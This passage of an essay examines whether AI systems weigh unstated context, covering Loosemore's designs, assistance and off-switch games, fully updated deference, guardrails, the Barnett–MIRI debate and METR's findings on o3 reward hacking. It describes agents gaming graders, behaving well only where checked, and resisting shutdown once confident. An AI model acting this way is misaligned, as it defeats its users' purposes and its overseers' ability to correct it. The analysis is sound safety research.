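An agent that loses track of a limit in this way may cause the same damage as one that never gave the limit any weight, but better memory or a timely reminder would help only the forgetful agent. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to fix forgetfulness, because an agent that forgets what it must not delete will probably forget deadlines and file names too.

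An agent's mistakes can help show whether it is forgetful or indifferent to its owner's limits. A forgetful agent makes mistakes that hinder its task as well as mistakes that help it. If an agent remembers every detail that helps it empty the inbox and overlooks only the owner's limits, forgetfulness is a poor explanation. Another test is to remind the agent of a limit and see whether it complies, but an indifferent agent might comply because the reminder suggests that someone is watching. A better test would be to remind the agent and then let it work where it has good reason to believe that nobody will check.

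## How the design of a system decides whether context reaches its goals

Two mail assistants can predict the same objections from their owner and still treat her messages differently, because only one has a scoring rule that counts her losses. Many AI systems have no identifiable scoring rule, so for each design it helps to ask how background knowledge could change what the system does. Loosemore thought the answer would settle most of the dispute. He argued that the frightening machines in the thought experiments all share one kind of design, and that any AI capable enough to be dangerous would have a different one.

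### A planner with an explicit utility function

Loosemore calls the first kind "Canonical Logical AI". Its core contains symbols that each stand for something in the world, and logical rules combine them into statements with some degree of truth, such as "the tax letter is in the inbox". A separate component stores the machine's goals as statements in the same format, breaks them into subgoals, and ranks possible states of the world with an expected utility function. Loosemore traces this design to the planning programs that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote around 1960.

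In a machine that chooses by scoring predicted outcomes with a fixed utility function, a new fact can change a choice only by changing a prediction. If a mail assistant of this kind learns that deleting a tax letter will lead to a fine for its owner, its score for deleting the letter stays the same unless the utility function counts fines or something they affect. It is easiest to imagine an AI knowing the context but not weighing it in this design, and a powerful maximiser tends to sacrifice whatever its utility function leaves out.

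Loosemore objects that a goal stored this way has a single point of failure. But a goal stored in one place is also much easier to repair than one spread across a network, because someone who reads the function can see that fines are missing and add them.

### Many weak constraints

Loosemore's alternative is a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", which works by constraint relaxation. Its elements may mean nothing individually, and they keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many of the weak constraints between them as they can. People seem to do something similar when they read a smudged word. The visible strokes, the neighbouring letters and the sense of the sentence all make some readings more likely, and the reader settles on the one that fits best overall.

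Loosemore expects the system's motives to work in the same way as its thinking. The wish for an empty inbox would be one influence among thousands, and no single part of the system would contain the goal. A simplified score for a plan shows why this might make it safer:

$$S = g - \sum_i w_i b_i$$

Here *g* is the support the plan gets from the goal, $b_i$ is 1 if the plan breaks constraint *i* and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is that constraint's weight. The system goes ahead with the plan if *S* is positive. (In a real network the constraints would also affect each other.) Suppose a plan gains 5 from the goal and breaks 40 background constraints, each with a weight of 0.3.

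| Case | Support from the goal | Weight of the broken constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 5 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | −7, rejected |
| Half the constraints are missing | 5 | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | −1, rejected |
| Support grows with output | 15 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | +3, goes ahead |
| System learned the constraints only as predictions | 5 | 40 × 0 = 0 | +5, goes ahead |

The first two rows best support Loosemore's argument. No single constraint could stop the plan, but together they outweigh the goal by 12 to 5, and they would still outweigh it if the developers had forgotten half of them. A list of strict rules with half the rules missing would not stop a plan that broke only the missing ones.

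The third row shows a limit to this protection. If clearing more messages keeps adding support while the weight of the broken constraints stays the same, a large enough plan will win. But a plan three times as large might also break three times as many constraints, and would then lose by 36 to 15. Developers could also cap the support the goal can provide.

The last row is more damaging to Loosemore's case. A network can learn that deleted tax letters and distressed owners go together, which will help it predict distress, but this won't make the network avoid causing distress unless something has also given distress a negative weight. Loosemore describes a design that lets context reach the decision, but doesn't say how much weight the context will have. He writes that a swarm system is really an AI in which "sanity checks" have become all of the work, but checking that a plan is consistent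 with the facts is different from checking that anyone would want it.

### Policies shaped by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. The resulting rule for choosing actions is its policy. A simple version changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each attempt by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

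where *R* is the reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If action *a* in situation *s* earned more than average, the change makes it more likely. Nothing in the formula requires the finished policy to contain a description of the reward, or of any goal.

Background knowledge affects the policy's choices if using it earned more reward during training. Suppose a mail assistant gains one point for each deletion, and a reviewer deducts 20 points whenever she notices that it deleted a message the inbox's owner needed. If she notices every such deletion, the assistant loses 19 points overall for each one. If she notices only one in 50, the average deduction is 0.4 points, so the assistant still gains 0.6 points on average. Training will discourage these deletions only if she notices more than one in 20. An assistant that can tell which inboxes she checks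 would earn the most points by keeping needed messages only in those inboxes.

A policy might also come to pursue the reward itself, or whatever makes developers keep the policy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* says that there have been "various signs of fitness-seeking motivations" in AI models. It adds that such motives might take little to satisfy. For example, if an AI wanted a high score from a grader, its developers could arrange one.

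Reward can also fail to teach a system to use context at all. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build a house in a version of Minecraft. The assistant could not see the plan, but it could watch the builder, a program that imitated human players. It gained a point for each correct change to a block and lost one for each incorrect change. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, easily learned to build houses when it knew the plan. When it didn't, most of its early guesses were wrong, and it learned to build little or nothing. The builder's movements contained a lot of information about the house, but the reward was too noisy for PPO to learn to use it.

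### Language models trained to follow instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. This teaches it a lot about what people want and take for granted, because that knowledge helps it predict what they write. At this stage the knowledge does not commit the model to any particular behavior, so it can continue a story about either a careful secretary or a careless one.

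Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and usually on rewards based on human ratings. A model that has learned to play a considerate assistant chooses its next words by predicting what that assistant would write, whereas in the logical planner, predicting what such an assistant would do and choosing what to do are separate steps. Constraints that the model first learned as predictions can therefore influence its choices, even if the developers don't list them.

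The weight depends on how the later training balances reward against what the model had already learned. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. If training finds the best trade-off, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the earlier model, *r* is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. Suppose the earlier model is 1,000 times as likely to check for a backup before deleting a file as to delete it at once, but deleting at once earns one extra point because it is quicker. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model is still about 135 times as likely to check. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 22 times as likely to delete at once. On a logarithmic scale the two influences simply add, so the model's considerate habits oppose the reward much as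 the 40 constraints opposed the goal.

Human ratings can reward considerate answers, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out that rating one answer at a time discourages a model from asking questions. A mail assistant trained this way might guess whether a file named "scan_0412" matters instead of asking.

When a model runs as an agent, its goals depend on the text it is given as well as on its training, so the same model can follow a limit in one session and fail to follow it in another. Developers may also train agents on long tasks and use an automatic test to judge success. If the test checks only that the inbox is empty, the training favours emptying it, whatever the model learned earlier about tax letters.

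### How far Loosemore's forecast has come true

In 2015, when neural networks were mostly components of other systems, Loosemore wrote that nobody had built a complete swarm relaxation system. He expected such systems to be the first real artificial intelligences and thought logical designs would never match humans. He noted that there were "precisely zero" logical systems at or near human level, compared with about seven billion swarm systems, by which he meant people.

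He was largely right about the kind of machine that would succeed. The most capable AI systems now rely on large neural networks. Most of their units have no clear meaning, their knowledge is spread over billions of connections, and they contain no explicit utility function. They also pick up unstated context far more easily than logic-based programs did.

The match is inexact because a typical language model passes information through a fixed number of layers, produces a piece of text, and repeats the process with that text added, rather than adjusting its elements until they settle. It can reconsider by writing out more reasoning, but it may stop before it notices a conflict.

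Capable systems can also combine the two designs. In an exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell calls AlphaZero and similar programs "old-fashioned search-tree players". AlphaZero's neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, but a search then compares lines of play by how likely they are to win. A machine can therefore have a network's flexible grasp of a situation and a planner's single goal.

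If Loosemore is right about how brains work, the seven billion human brains he cites show that swarm systems can be generally intelligent. But a system with this design isn't necessarily decent, since the brain of the fraudster Bernard Madoff presumably worked by constraint relaxation too.

What Loosemore did not consider is how training would set the weights. He wanted to avoid putting the goal in one place, but reinforcement learning brings back a single number, the reward, and adjusts the whole network to increase it. Return to the plan that scored −7, and suppose the network goes ahead with a plan of score *S* with probability

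$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

The network will choose this plan about once in 1,100 attempts, or about 900 times in a million training attempts. If the reward counts only output, each success strengthens the goal's support or weakens the constraints, which makes the network slightly more likely to try the plan again. If each adjustment cut every constraint's weight by 5%, their total weight would fall from 12 to below 5 after 18 adjustments, and the network would then usually choose the plan.

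Reinforcement learning can also strengthen the constraints if the reward falls whenever the system breaks one. So it can make a swarm system more or less considerate, depending on what the reward covers. Nothing in the design guarantees that a swarm system will be "inherently stable", although Loosemore expected it to be. The same is true of a logical AI that rebuilt itself as a swarm system, as he predicted it would.

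### Learning the objective from people

Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), tries to solve the problem by not giving the machine a known objective at all. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn from what the person does. It ranks an action *a* by

$$EU(a) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid e)\,E[U_i \mid a]$$

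where each $U_i$ is a utility function the person might have and *e* is the evidence so far. In the logical planner, a fact about what the owner wants could affect only the predicted outcomes. Here it also changes how much each possible utility function counts, so context reaches the machine's goals by design.

Uncertainty can also give the machine a reason to accept correction. In one of Russell's examples, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so booking without asking has an expected value of +10. If the robot proposes the booking and lets her refuse, there is a 60% chance that she will want it, and in those cases it is worth +30 on average, so asking has a higher expected value, +18.

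The advantage depends on Alice deciding sensibly. If she tossed a coin, asking would be worth only +5, and the robot would do better to book the room. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) concludes that a machine's incentive to accept correction comes from uncertainty about its objective, and is weaker when people make mistakes more often. The incentive also depends on what each side can observe. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a machine always has an incentive to defer if the person knows everything it knows, and has none if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can sometimes make the machine defer less.

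Assistance games are hard to compute, and for years researchers studied them only in tiny worlds. The Minecraft experiment is much larger, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. PPO failed there, but the researchers succeeded with a method that separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the builder's moves and the likely reward, and a search uses those predictions to plan. The assistant built about a quarter of each house and saved a simulated builder about 65 actions. Human players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the rest without being told.

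This is good evidence that a machine can act on wishes that nobody has stated. But the designers had decided in advance that the assistant could consider only wishes for houses on a small grid. If a player had wanted to leave part of the site untouched for a reason unrelated to the house, the assistant could not have represented that wish.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing the same with language models. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant initially knows nothing about, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by fooling the user. It would learn to respect unstated limits only if the judge took them into account.

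Even an uncertain machine can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot and a person taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape the person wants, the next block has to go at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot initially gives the person's shape a probability of *b*. If the person puts a block at the side, a robot that assumes the person is simply building, and choosing at random between equally good moves, raises this to

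$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* was 0.25, the result is only 0.4. The robot still rates the other shape as more likely, so it puts a block on top, completing that shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot completes the same shape by putting one at the side. Whenever *b* is below a third, the person cannot prevent the wrong shape.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot treats the person's moves as communication. Someone who wanted the other shape could have shown that by putting a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the shape that needs one there. They prove that this resolves the uncertainty in one step, but only for tasks in which each goal has a move that can identify it. The method also relies on people trying to be understood. A person who wanted the other shape but happened to start at the side would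 mislead the robot, though Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the method still makes the robot more responsive to what people do.

### When the uncertainty runs out

The best-known objection to assistance games is that a machine that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument, and Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush to switch it off, so it concludes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples.

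Suppose that, by the AI's own standard, perfect success is worth 100. Making half paperclips and half staples would be worth 50. Letting the programmers switch it off and pursue their own aims would be worth 70, because they know which product they want. If these were its only choices, it would let them switch it off. But it could also resist, find out which product people want, and then make it, which might be worth 95. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain.

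*The Off-Switch Game* avoids this problem by assuming that the machine learns about the objective only from the person's use of the switch, which the paper lists as an important limitation. A real AI could also read people's messages or ask them questions.

Becoming certain of its objective would do little harm if the machine had learned the right one. The danger is that every objective it considers is wrong. Bayesian learning cannot raise the probability of a utility function if that probability starts at zero, so no amount of evidence would lead the AI in the example to conclude that people want neither paperclips nor staples.

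Russell thinks this makes the example unfair. In his view, an AI could become certain of such a terrible objective only if its designers had ruled out everything else from the start. He adds that if the true objective was missing but the AI found one that gave 99.9% of the value, people would probably still be much better off with its help than without it. He also says the AI would ask before continuing to observe people, unless it was certain that this was harmless.

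Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that by that point, any learning rule people currently know how to write would have led it far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

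Suppose a mail assistant learns what its owner values from which messages she opens. She never opens the tax letter, because she dreads it and plans to deal with it in April. The assistant concludes that she doesn't want it, and becomes more confident each day she avoids it. More of the same evidence won't help, because the fault is in how the assistant interprets it. The mistake is easy to fix if she can still tell the assistant that it is wrong, and it treats her correction as better evidence than her clicks.

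The objection therefore shows that uncertainty cannot replace a good learning rule, but it doesn't show that learning people's values is a bad approach. Russell compares learning values to finding the square root of an enormous number, where writing a correct algorithm is much easier than guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values would probably be far simpler than a full description of them, but he doubts that anyone has such a rule or knows how to make a deep learning system follow it. The Minecraft assistant is partial evidence against the second doubt. Its developers trained a neural network to play an assistance game, but they could specify every possible goal exactly.

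### Built-in costs and guardrails

LeCun proposes a planner with neural networks in place of logic. In slides from a 2022 talk, LeCun (2022) describes a world model that predicts how each action would change the state of the world. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

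Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the cost has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. It covers such things as damage to the machine and violations of built-in guardrails on its behaviour. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

Background knowledge enters this system through the world model and the critic. The critic might learn that deleting files without checking for backups often leads to a violation later. But it only predicts costs that are already built in, so it cannot discover that some new kind of outcome is bad. This makes the design closer to Loosemore's logical planner than to his swarm, although networks do most of its processing. Training cannot erode a hard-wired limit, as it could the 40 weak constraints, but it cannot add a missing one either. Built-in costs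 are also difficult to write, and CHAI's *Our Research* says that "no one knows how to turn 'be good for humanity' into an optimization problem."

LeCun's slides also describe training a faster policy to copy the planner's choices, so that the system can act without planning each time. The copy would probably stay within the guardrails in familiar situations, but in an unfamiliar one it might choose an action that the planner would have rejected, because it doesn't calculate the cost.

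A large enough gain can outweigh a guardrail with a fixed weight, just as it can outweigh the constraints in the table. One remedy is to let the weight change. *SafeDreamer* (2023) trains agents that plan with a world model and keep separate totals for reward and cost. It balances the two with a Lagrangian method, which in its usual form raises the weight on cost while cost exceeds a set limit. In the example where the goal's support grew to 15, the plan would be rejected once the weight of each constraint rose from 0.3 to above 0.375.

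A stricter remedy is to rank some considerations so high that no amount of anything else, including progress toward the goal, can outweigh them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for preferences of this kind, which mathematicians call non-Archimedean. But if every deletion has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying something irreplaceable, an assistant that ranks avoiding that loss above everything else will never delete anything. Developers would have to decide how small a risk must be before the assistant can ignore it, which brings back the problem of choosing a weight.

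Researchers have begun adding similar checks to language-model agents. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict the short-term and long-term results of an agent's actions on a computer and compares them with a written safety policy. It found that looking ahead helped to catch long-term risks, but that such guardrails depend on the quality of their reasoning and of the policy they enforce. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions more influence over an agent did not steadily make it safer. Using predictions to restrict the agent's actions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and settings, and the agent sometimes finished fewer tasks. Better predictions would fix some of these failures, but they would not stop an agent from deleting a tax letter if the written policy did not count the deletion as harm.

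## Whether language models' grasp of human intentions settles the dispute

A written safety policy may leave out tax letters, but a language model asked what could go wrong when clearing an inbox will usually mention important documents without any prompting. Some people think this refutes the old warnings about machines that ignore whatever their makers left unsaid. The ability bears on three separate questions:

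- Can a model state the unstated limits of a task?
- Can developers use that ability as a target when they train a system?
- Does the trained system keep to the limits under pressure?

In most ordinary cases, leading models can already state the limits that humans take for granted. The disagreement is mainly about how much this helps with training, and whether it is any evidence of how a system will act when it has a strong reason to break those limits.

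### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, made the most careful case that language models should change people's minds. In October 2023 he argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was evidence that alignment is easier than researchers at MIRI had thought. He says explicitly that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger did not expect AI to misunderstand human values, though readers often take him to mean that they did. He also does not claim that GPT-4 cares about people.

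Barnett's claim is about the problem of producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as a person can. MIRI called this problem value identification or value specification. A superintelligence that merely understood human values would not be such a function, because it "might lie to you, or simply stay silent". GPT-4 gives sensible answers to most ethical questions, and anyone can read them. Barnett expected developers to be able to describe almost any outcome to a similar model soon and use its answer as a "human value function".

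Barnett points out that someone can fail to do what you intended either because your instructions didn't capture your intentions or because they did but the person doesn't want to obey. He thinks MIRI expected both problems to be hard in AI, and that language models have made it much easier to capture intentions. He is uncertain how hard it is to make an AI care about those intentions. He suspects that MIRI expected machines to master language only just before they matched humans in general, which would have been too late to help with alignment. Yudkowsky has confirmed that MIRI did not expect GPT-4.

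### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is a different and much harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need good bearings, but a lack of them isn't why nobody can build one.

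Barnett accepted another participant's summary of his position, that a programmer could now specify roughly human values with a line of code that asks GPT what is good. A critic replied that a program could just as easily call a random phone number and ask whoever answered. Bensinger similarly asked what problem consulting a model solved, since an AI could always have consulted a human.

Language models' grasp of human intentions solves at least one practical problem. Suppose training an assistant takes a million judgements, and a person needs a minute for each. One person would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, while many copies of a model could finish in a day. Another participant added that a stranger on the phone would lack context and could not follow the reasoning of a much more intelligent machine, while a language model could be part of the machine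 itself. These advantages make the judgements faster to obtain and better informed, but they don't give the machine a reason to act on those judgements.

Soares made a different objection. He said the hard part of specifying values had always been "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", rather than working out what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Such concepts would still lead to good results when a powerful system searched for whatever satisfied them best. He doubts that ordinary people can single them out directly, so a model that matched people would not be enough. He also thinks that choosing what to optimise for is less than a fifth of the alignment problem.

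Barnett thinks this standard is unreasonably high. He says the older essays required only the judgements a person would actually make, and that Yudkowsky himself has described the goal as an AI that doesn't kill everyone, not one with perfect values.

### What the older texts say

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky's 2007 essay about the Outcome Pump, gives each side some support. Much of it describes failed attempts to write a wish down. It quotes a wish for immortality whose detailed wording is meant to rule out any illness lasting more than ten days in a row. Yudkowsky says each patch brings a wish closer to being a "giant lookup table" of the wisher's judgements. As Barnett says, a device that could supply those judgements on request would remove much of this difficulty.

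But the essay also describes a genie that you can safely ask to do whatever you *should* wish for. Yudkowsky concludes that "the only safe genie is a genie that shares all your judgment criteria". A language model can recite a person's criteria without sharing them, so this passage supports his account of what he meant.

Bensinger's 2013 essay about the genie that doesn't care is also mixed. Bensinger argues there that programmers can't just tell a young AI to become friendly later, because "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean". That was partly a problem of specification, which is less serious now that a training process can consult a model that knows roughly what the programmers mean. Barnett notes that the genie's fault is caring *too much* about the function it was given, and Bensinger agrees. Bensinger has since criticised the essay, which he wrote before he worked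 at MIRI, for seeming to assume that people could hand-write a utility function and give it to an AI.

Bostrom's 2014 book also treats defining happiness as a difficulty for the programmer, without suggesting that the machine would misunderstand him.

Barnett's best evidence comes from slightly later. In a 2017 talk, Soares called the story of Mickey Mouse's magic broom, which floods a room while filling a cauldron, a fairly realistic picture of AI. He said the first difficulty was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. MIRI's research agenda from the same year says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". It adds that understanding those intentions would not be enough, and suggests that machines could learn values from data, as they learn to recognise cats.

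Bensinger denies that MIRI ever regarded an explicit function matching human judgement as an important part of the problem. This is hard to reconcile with Arbital's page on fully updated deference, which describes a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value. The page says that having such a function "probably solves the whole problem". But that function would have to capture human values perfectly, and Barnett claims only that models can match an average person.

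Soares had also written in 2016 that it would not be easy to extract human preferences safely from a model of a human. Bensinger explains that this meant finding the preferences in an AI's model of a person and connecting them to the AI's own goals, so that the connection holds when the AI's understanding of the world changes. The same paper gives the example of an AI told to make diamond, which its programmers define in terms of carbon atoms. When the AI learns that atoms consist of smaller particles, it may no longer find anything in its model of the world that counts as carbon. GPT-4's ability to answer questions in English doesn't show how to keep a goal connected to the right thing through such changes.

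Barnett is right that MIRI treated specifying values as a serious difficulty, and language models are good evidence that this difficulty is smaller than MIRI suggested. But MIRI's texts from before GPT-4 also describe the difficulty of making a machine act on the specification, so the replies to Barnett rely on a point MIRI had already made.

### Using a model's judgement in training

Developers already use models' judgements as training targets. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles in ordinary language. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the revised answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers use these choices to train a preference model, whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement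 learning.

For a mail assistant, one principle might be "Do not destroy anything the owner may need." The grader would rate an assistant that archived the tax letter higher than one that deleted it, even though the principle does not mention taxes. Programmers can therefore write a vague principle and rely on the grader's common sense to apply it, which answers part of the old objection that they would have to foresee every case.

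*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on value alignment, raises two concerns about such methods. Most of the papers leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences, which can reduce complicated ideas to a choice between two answers. Researchers are also replacing human annotators with synthetic data and model judges, which could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values a model learns. For instance, if a model judge overlooks something that matters to a particular group, there may be no annotator from that group to notice.

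### Satisfying the grader without serving the purpose

A grader can be right about what people want and still reward the wrong behaviour. If it reads the mail assistant's report but cannot see the mailbox, it will favour an assistant that writes "I checked for backups before deleting", whether or not the assistant did. Giving the grader access to the mailbox would solve that problem, but might still not reveal that an old photograph exists nowhere else.

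Barnett and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed a proposal to use a model's judgments as the reward for training an agent. Barnett gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working if developers also solved several other problems, including how to make the agent adopt the intended objective. Kokotajlo asked which objective was intended, because several would earn the same reward in ordinary training. He imagined an agent that reads a paper containing text that fools the grading model into scoring a harmful answer highly.

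| What the agent pursues | Ordinary task | It finds text that fools the grader | It can tamper with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score, however it gets one | Does the task well | Uses the text | Tampers |
| A high score from a grader that nobody has tampered with | Does the task well | Uses the text | Leaves the grader alone |
| What people actually want | Does the task well | Ignores the text | Leaves the grader alone |

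Kokotajlo took Barnett to mean the objective in the middle row. It rules out tampering, but an agent with that objective would still exploit the grader's honest mistakes.

How often those mistakes matter depends on how hard the system searches for a high score. Suppose a grader gives an ordinary good plan 8 points, which is what it is really worth to the owner. One plan in 10,000 fools the grader into awarding 10 points although it is worth nothing. If the system generates *n* plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks a worthless plan is

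$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

With the grader's accuracy unchanged, increasing the number of plans from 10 to 10,000 raises the chance from about 0.1% to about 63% and lowers the average value to the owner from almost 8 to about 2.9.

This is a good reason to take Soares's standard seriously for a very powerful system, even if it is too demanding for an ordinary assistant. Barnett partly agrees that developers would still need better ways to supervise superintelligent AI. One reason he gives is that a human-level specification could have strange faults that appear only under extreme optimisation. The computer scientist David Krueger adds that an AI might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit any difference between its values and people's.

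### Whether understanding makes caring easier to learn

A model that already understands human values might need very little training to adopt them. Another participant in the 2023 discussion objected that a better understanding of the world makes *every* goal easier to learn, including bad ones. Suppose training tends to produce the simplest goal that leads to good behaviour in training. Let $K(g \mid M)$ be the number of bits needed to pick out a goal *g*, given everything the model *M* already knows. The relative likelihood of two goals is then roughly

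$$\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} = 2^{\,K(g_2 \mid M) - K(g_1 \mid M)}$$

If it takes 1,000 bits to pick out "help people" and 990 to pick out "win their approval", approval is 1,024 times as likely. A model with a much better understanding might need only 30 and 20 bits, but approval would remain 1,024 times as likely because the gap is still 10 bits.

The argument is right that making a good goal easy to learn doesn't necessarily make it easier to learn than its rivals. But it doesn't show that seeking approval is a simpler goal than helping people, and nobody has measured how simple either goal is for a real model. Human writing describes helping people in great detail, so learning from it could narrow the gap or reverse it. Developers can also choose training examples in which helping people and pleasing them lead to different actions, which would count directly against the approval goal.

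Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting preferences and having them is also less clear in a language model, which can act considerately by predicting what a considerate assistant would write. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't in some sense hold them. That is a reasonable objection to confident claims that current models don't care at all, but the model may act considerately only in situations that resemble its training.

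### The exchange since 2023

Barnett and Yudkowsky argued again after Yudkowsky added his May 2024 note to the Outcome Pump essay. Yudkowsky said that nobody can connect a value function directly to an AI, because the function has to exist as something physical. If a person expresses approval by pressing a button, the AI may find that the best way to get the button pressed is to drug the person or build a robot to seize it.

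Barnett answered that he expected supervisors to stay in control, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one and developers can get help from tools that have no goals of their own. His reply is convincing for tasks whose results people can inspect. Anyone can check whether a tax letter is still in a folder, even if they couldn't have sorted 5,000 messages themselves. The reply is less convincing for a plan whose effects will take years to appear, or for an AI that can influence its own supervisors.

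In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares shifted the argument from hand-written goals to the unintended preferences that training might produce. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers little evidence for its conclusion. They argue that developers can adjust a model much more precisely than evolution could adjust humans, that the failures seen so far look human rather than alien, and that AI has become safer through repeated improvement. A critic replied on LessWrong that even if developers succeed in aligning weak models, they still need to get the first sufficiently powerful one right. The reply is partly persuasive, but if no success with weaker models could count as evidence for optimism, Barnett and colleagues would have good reason to call the position unfalsifiable.

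Some participants have said what would change their minds. Soares, for example, suggested training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He would be somewhat impressed if it independently proposed an indirect approach, such as working out what people would want after careful reflection. He admitted that the test is only loosely related to the ability in question. It also would not show what the model cares about.

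One participant, who thinks current models already care about people's preferences to some extent, proposed a more relevant test. To him, the important question is whether a much more powerful AI would care about them reliably. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody could trick into ignoring their safeguards, without separate filters to block dangerous requests or answers.

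When Wu and colleagues gave models impossible requests, the models often failed to use facts they knew. This is another reason not to infer how a model will act from what it knows. A model could grade other systems' answers well and still make the same mistakes in its own tasks.

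## What tests and incidents with current models show

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program. o3 wrote one that found the correct answer inside the scoring software and returned it without calculating anything. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

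METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its evident purpose. Older systems that did this usually didn't understand what people wanted. One that learned to play the game CoastRunners, for example, had no general knowledge of what the objects on the screen represented. METR argues that o3 understands what users want, so a lack of ability can't explain its cheating.

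How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks are also harder. METR knows of only one case in which a human tester cheated in a similar way, although the testers had a financial incentive to score well. They also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

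o3's "no" shows less than it seems to, because METR had just drawn its attention to the user's intention. A model can classify a plan correctly when asked and still not have considered the question while planning, which would be a case of *not applying* context. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating *was* what the user intended.

A second test helps distinguish between these possibilities. METR added a reminder to one of the tasks, telling o3 to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs without the reminder and 19 of 20 with it, according to a table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). That difference could easily be chance, but if o3 had simply overlooked the designer's intention, the reminder should have made cheating much rarer. o3 also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as helping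 scientists with research that had real-world consequences, though METR expected o3 to notice that the scenario was contrived.

This is good evidence that one model gave context very little or no weight on a narrow range of tasks.

### When the tests contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easier to count. The researchers took existing programming tasks and had a language model change the tests so that they contradicted the written description. In one task, the correct answer to a counting problem is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models being tested to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A program that follows the description will fail, so a model can pass only by breaking its instructions.

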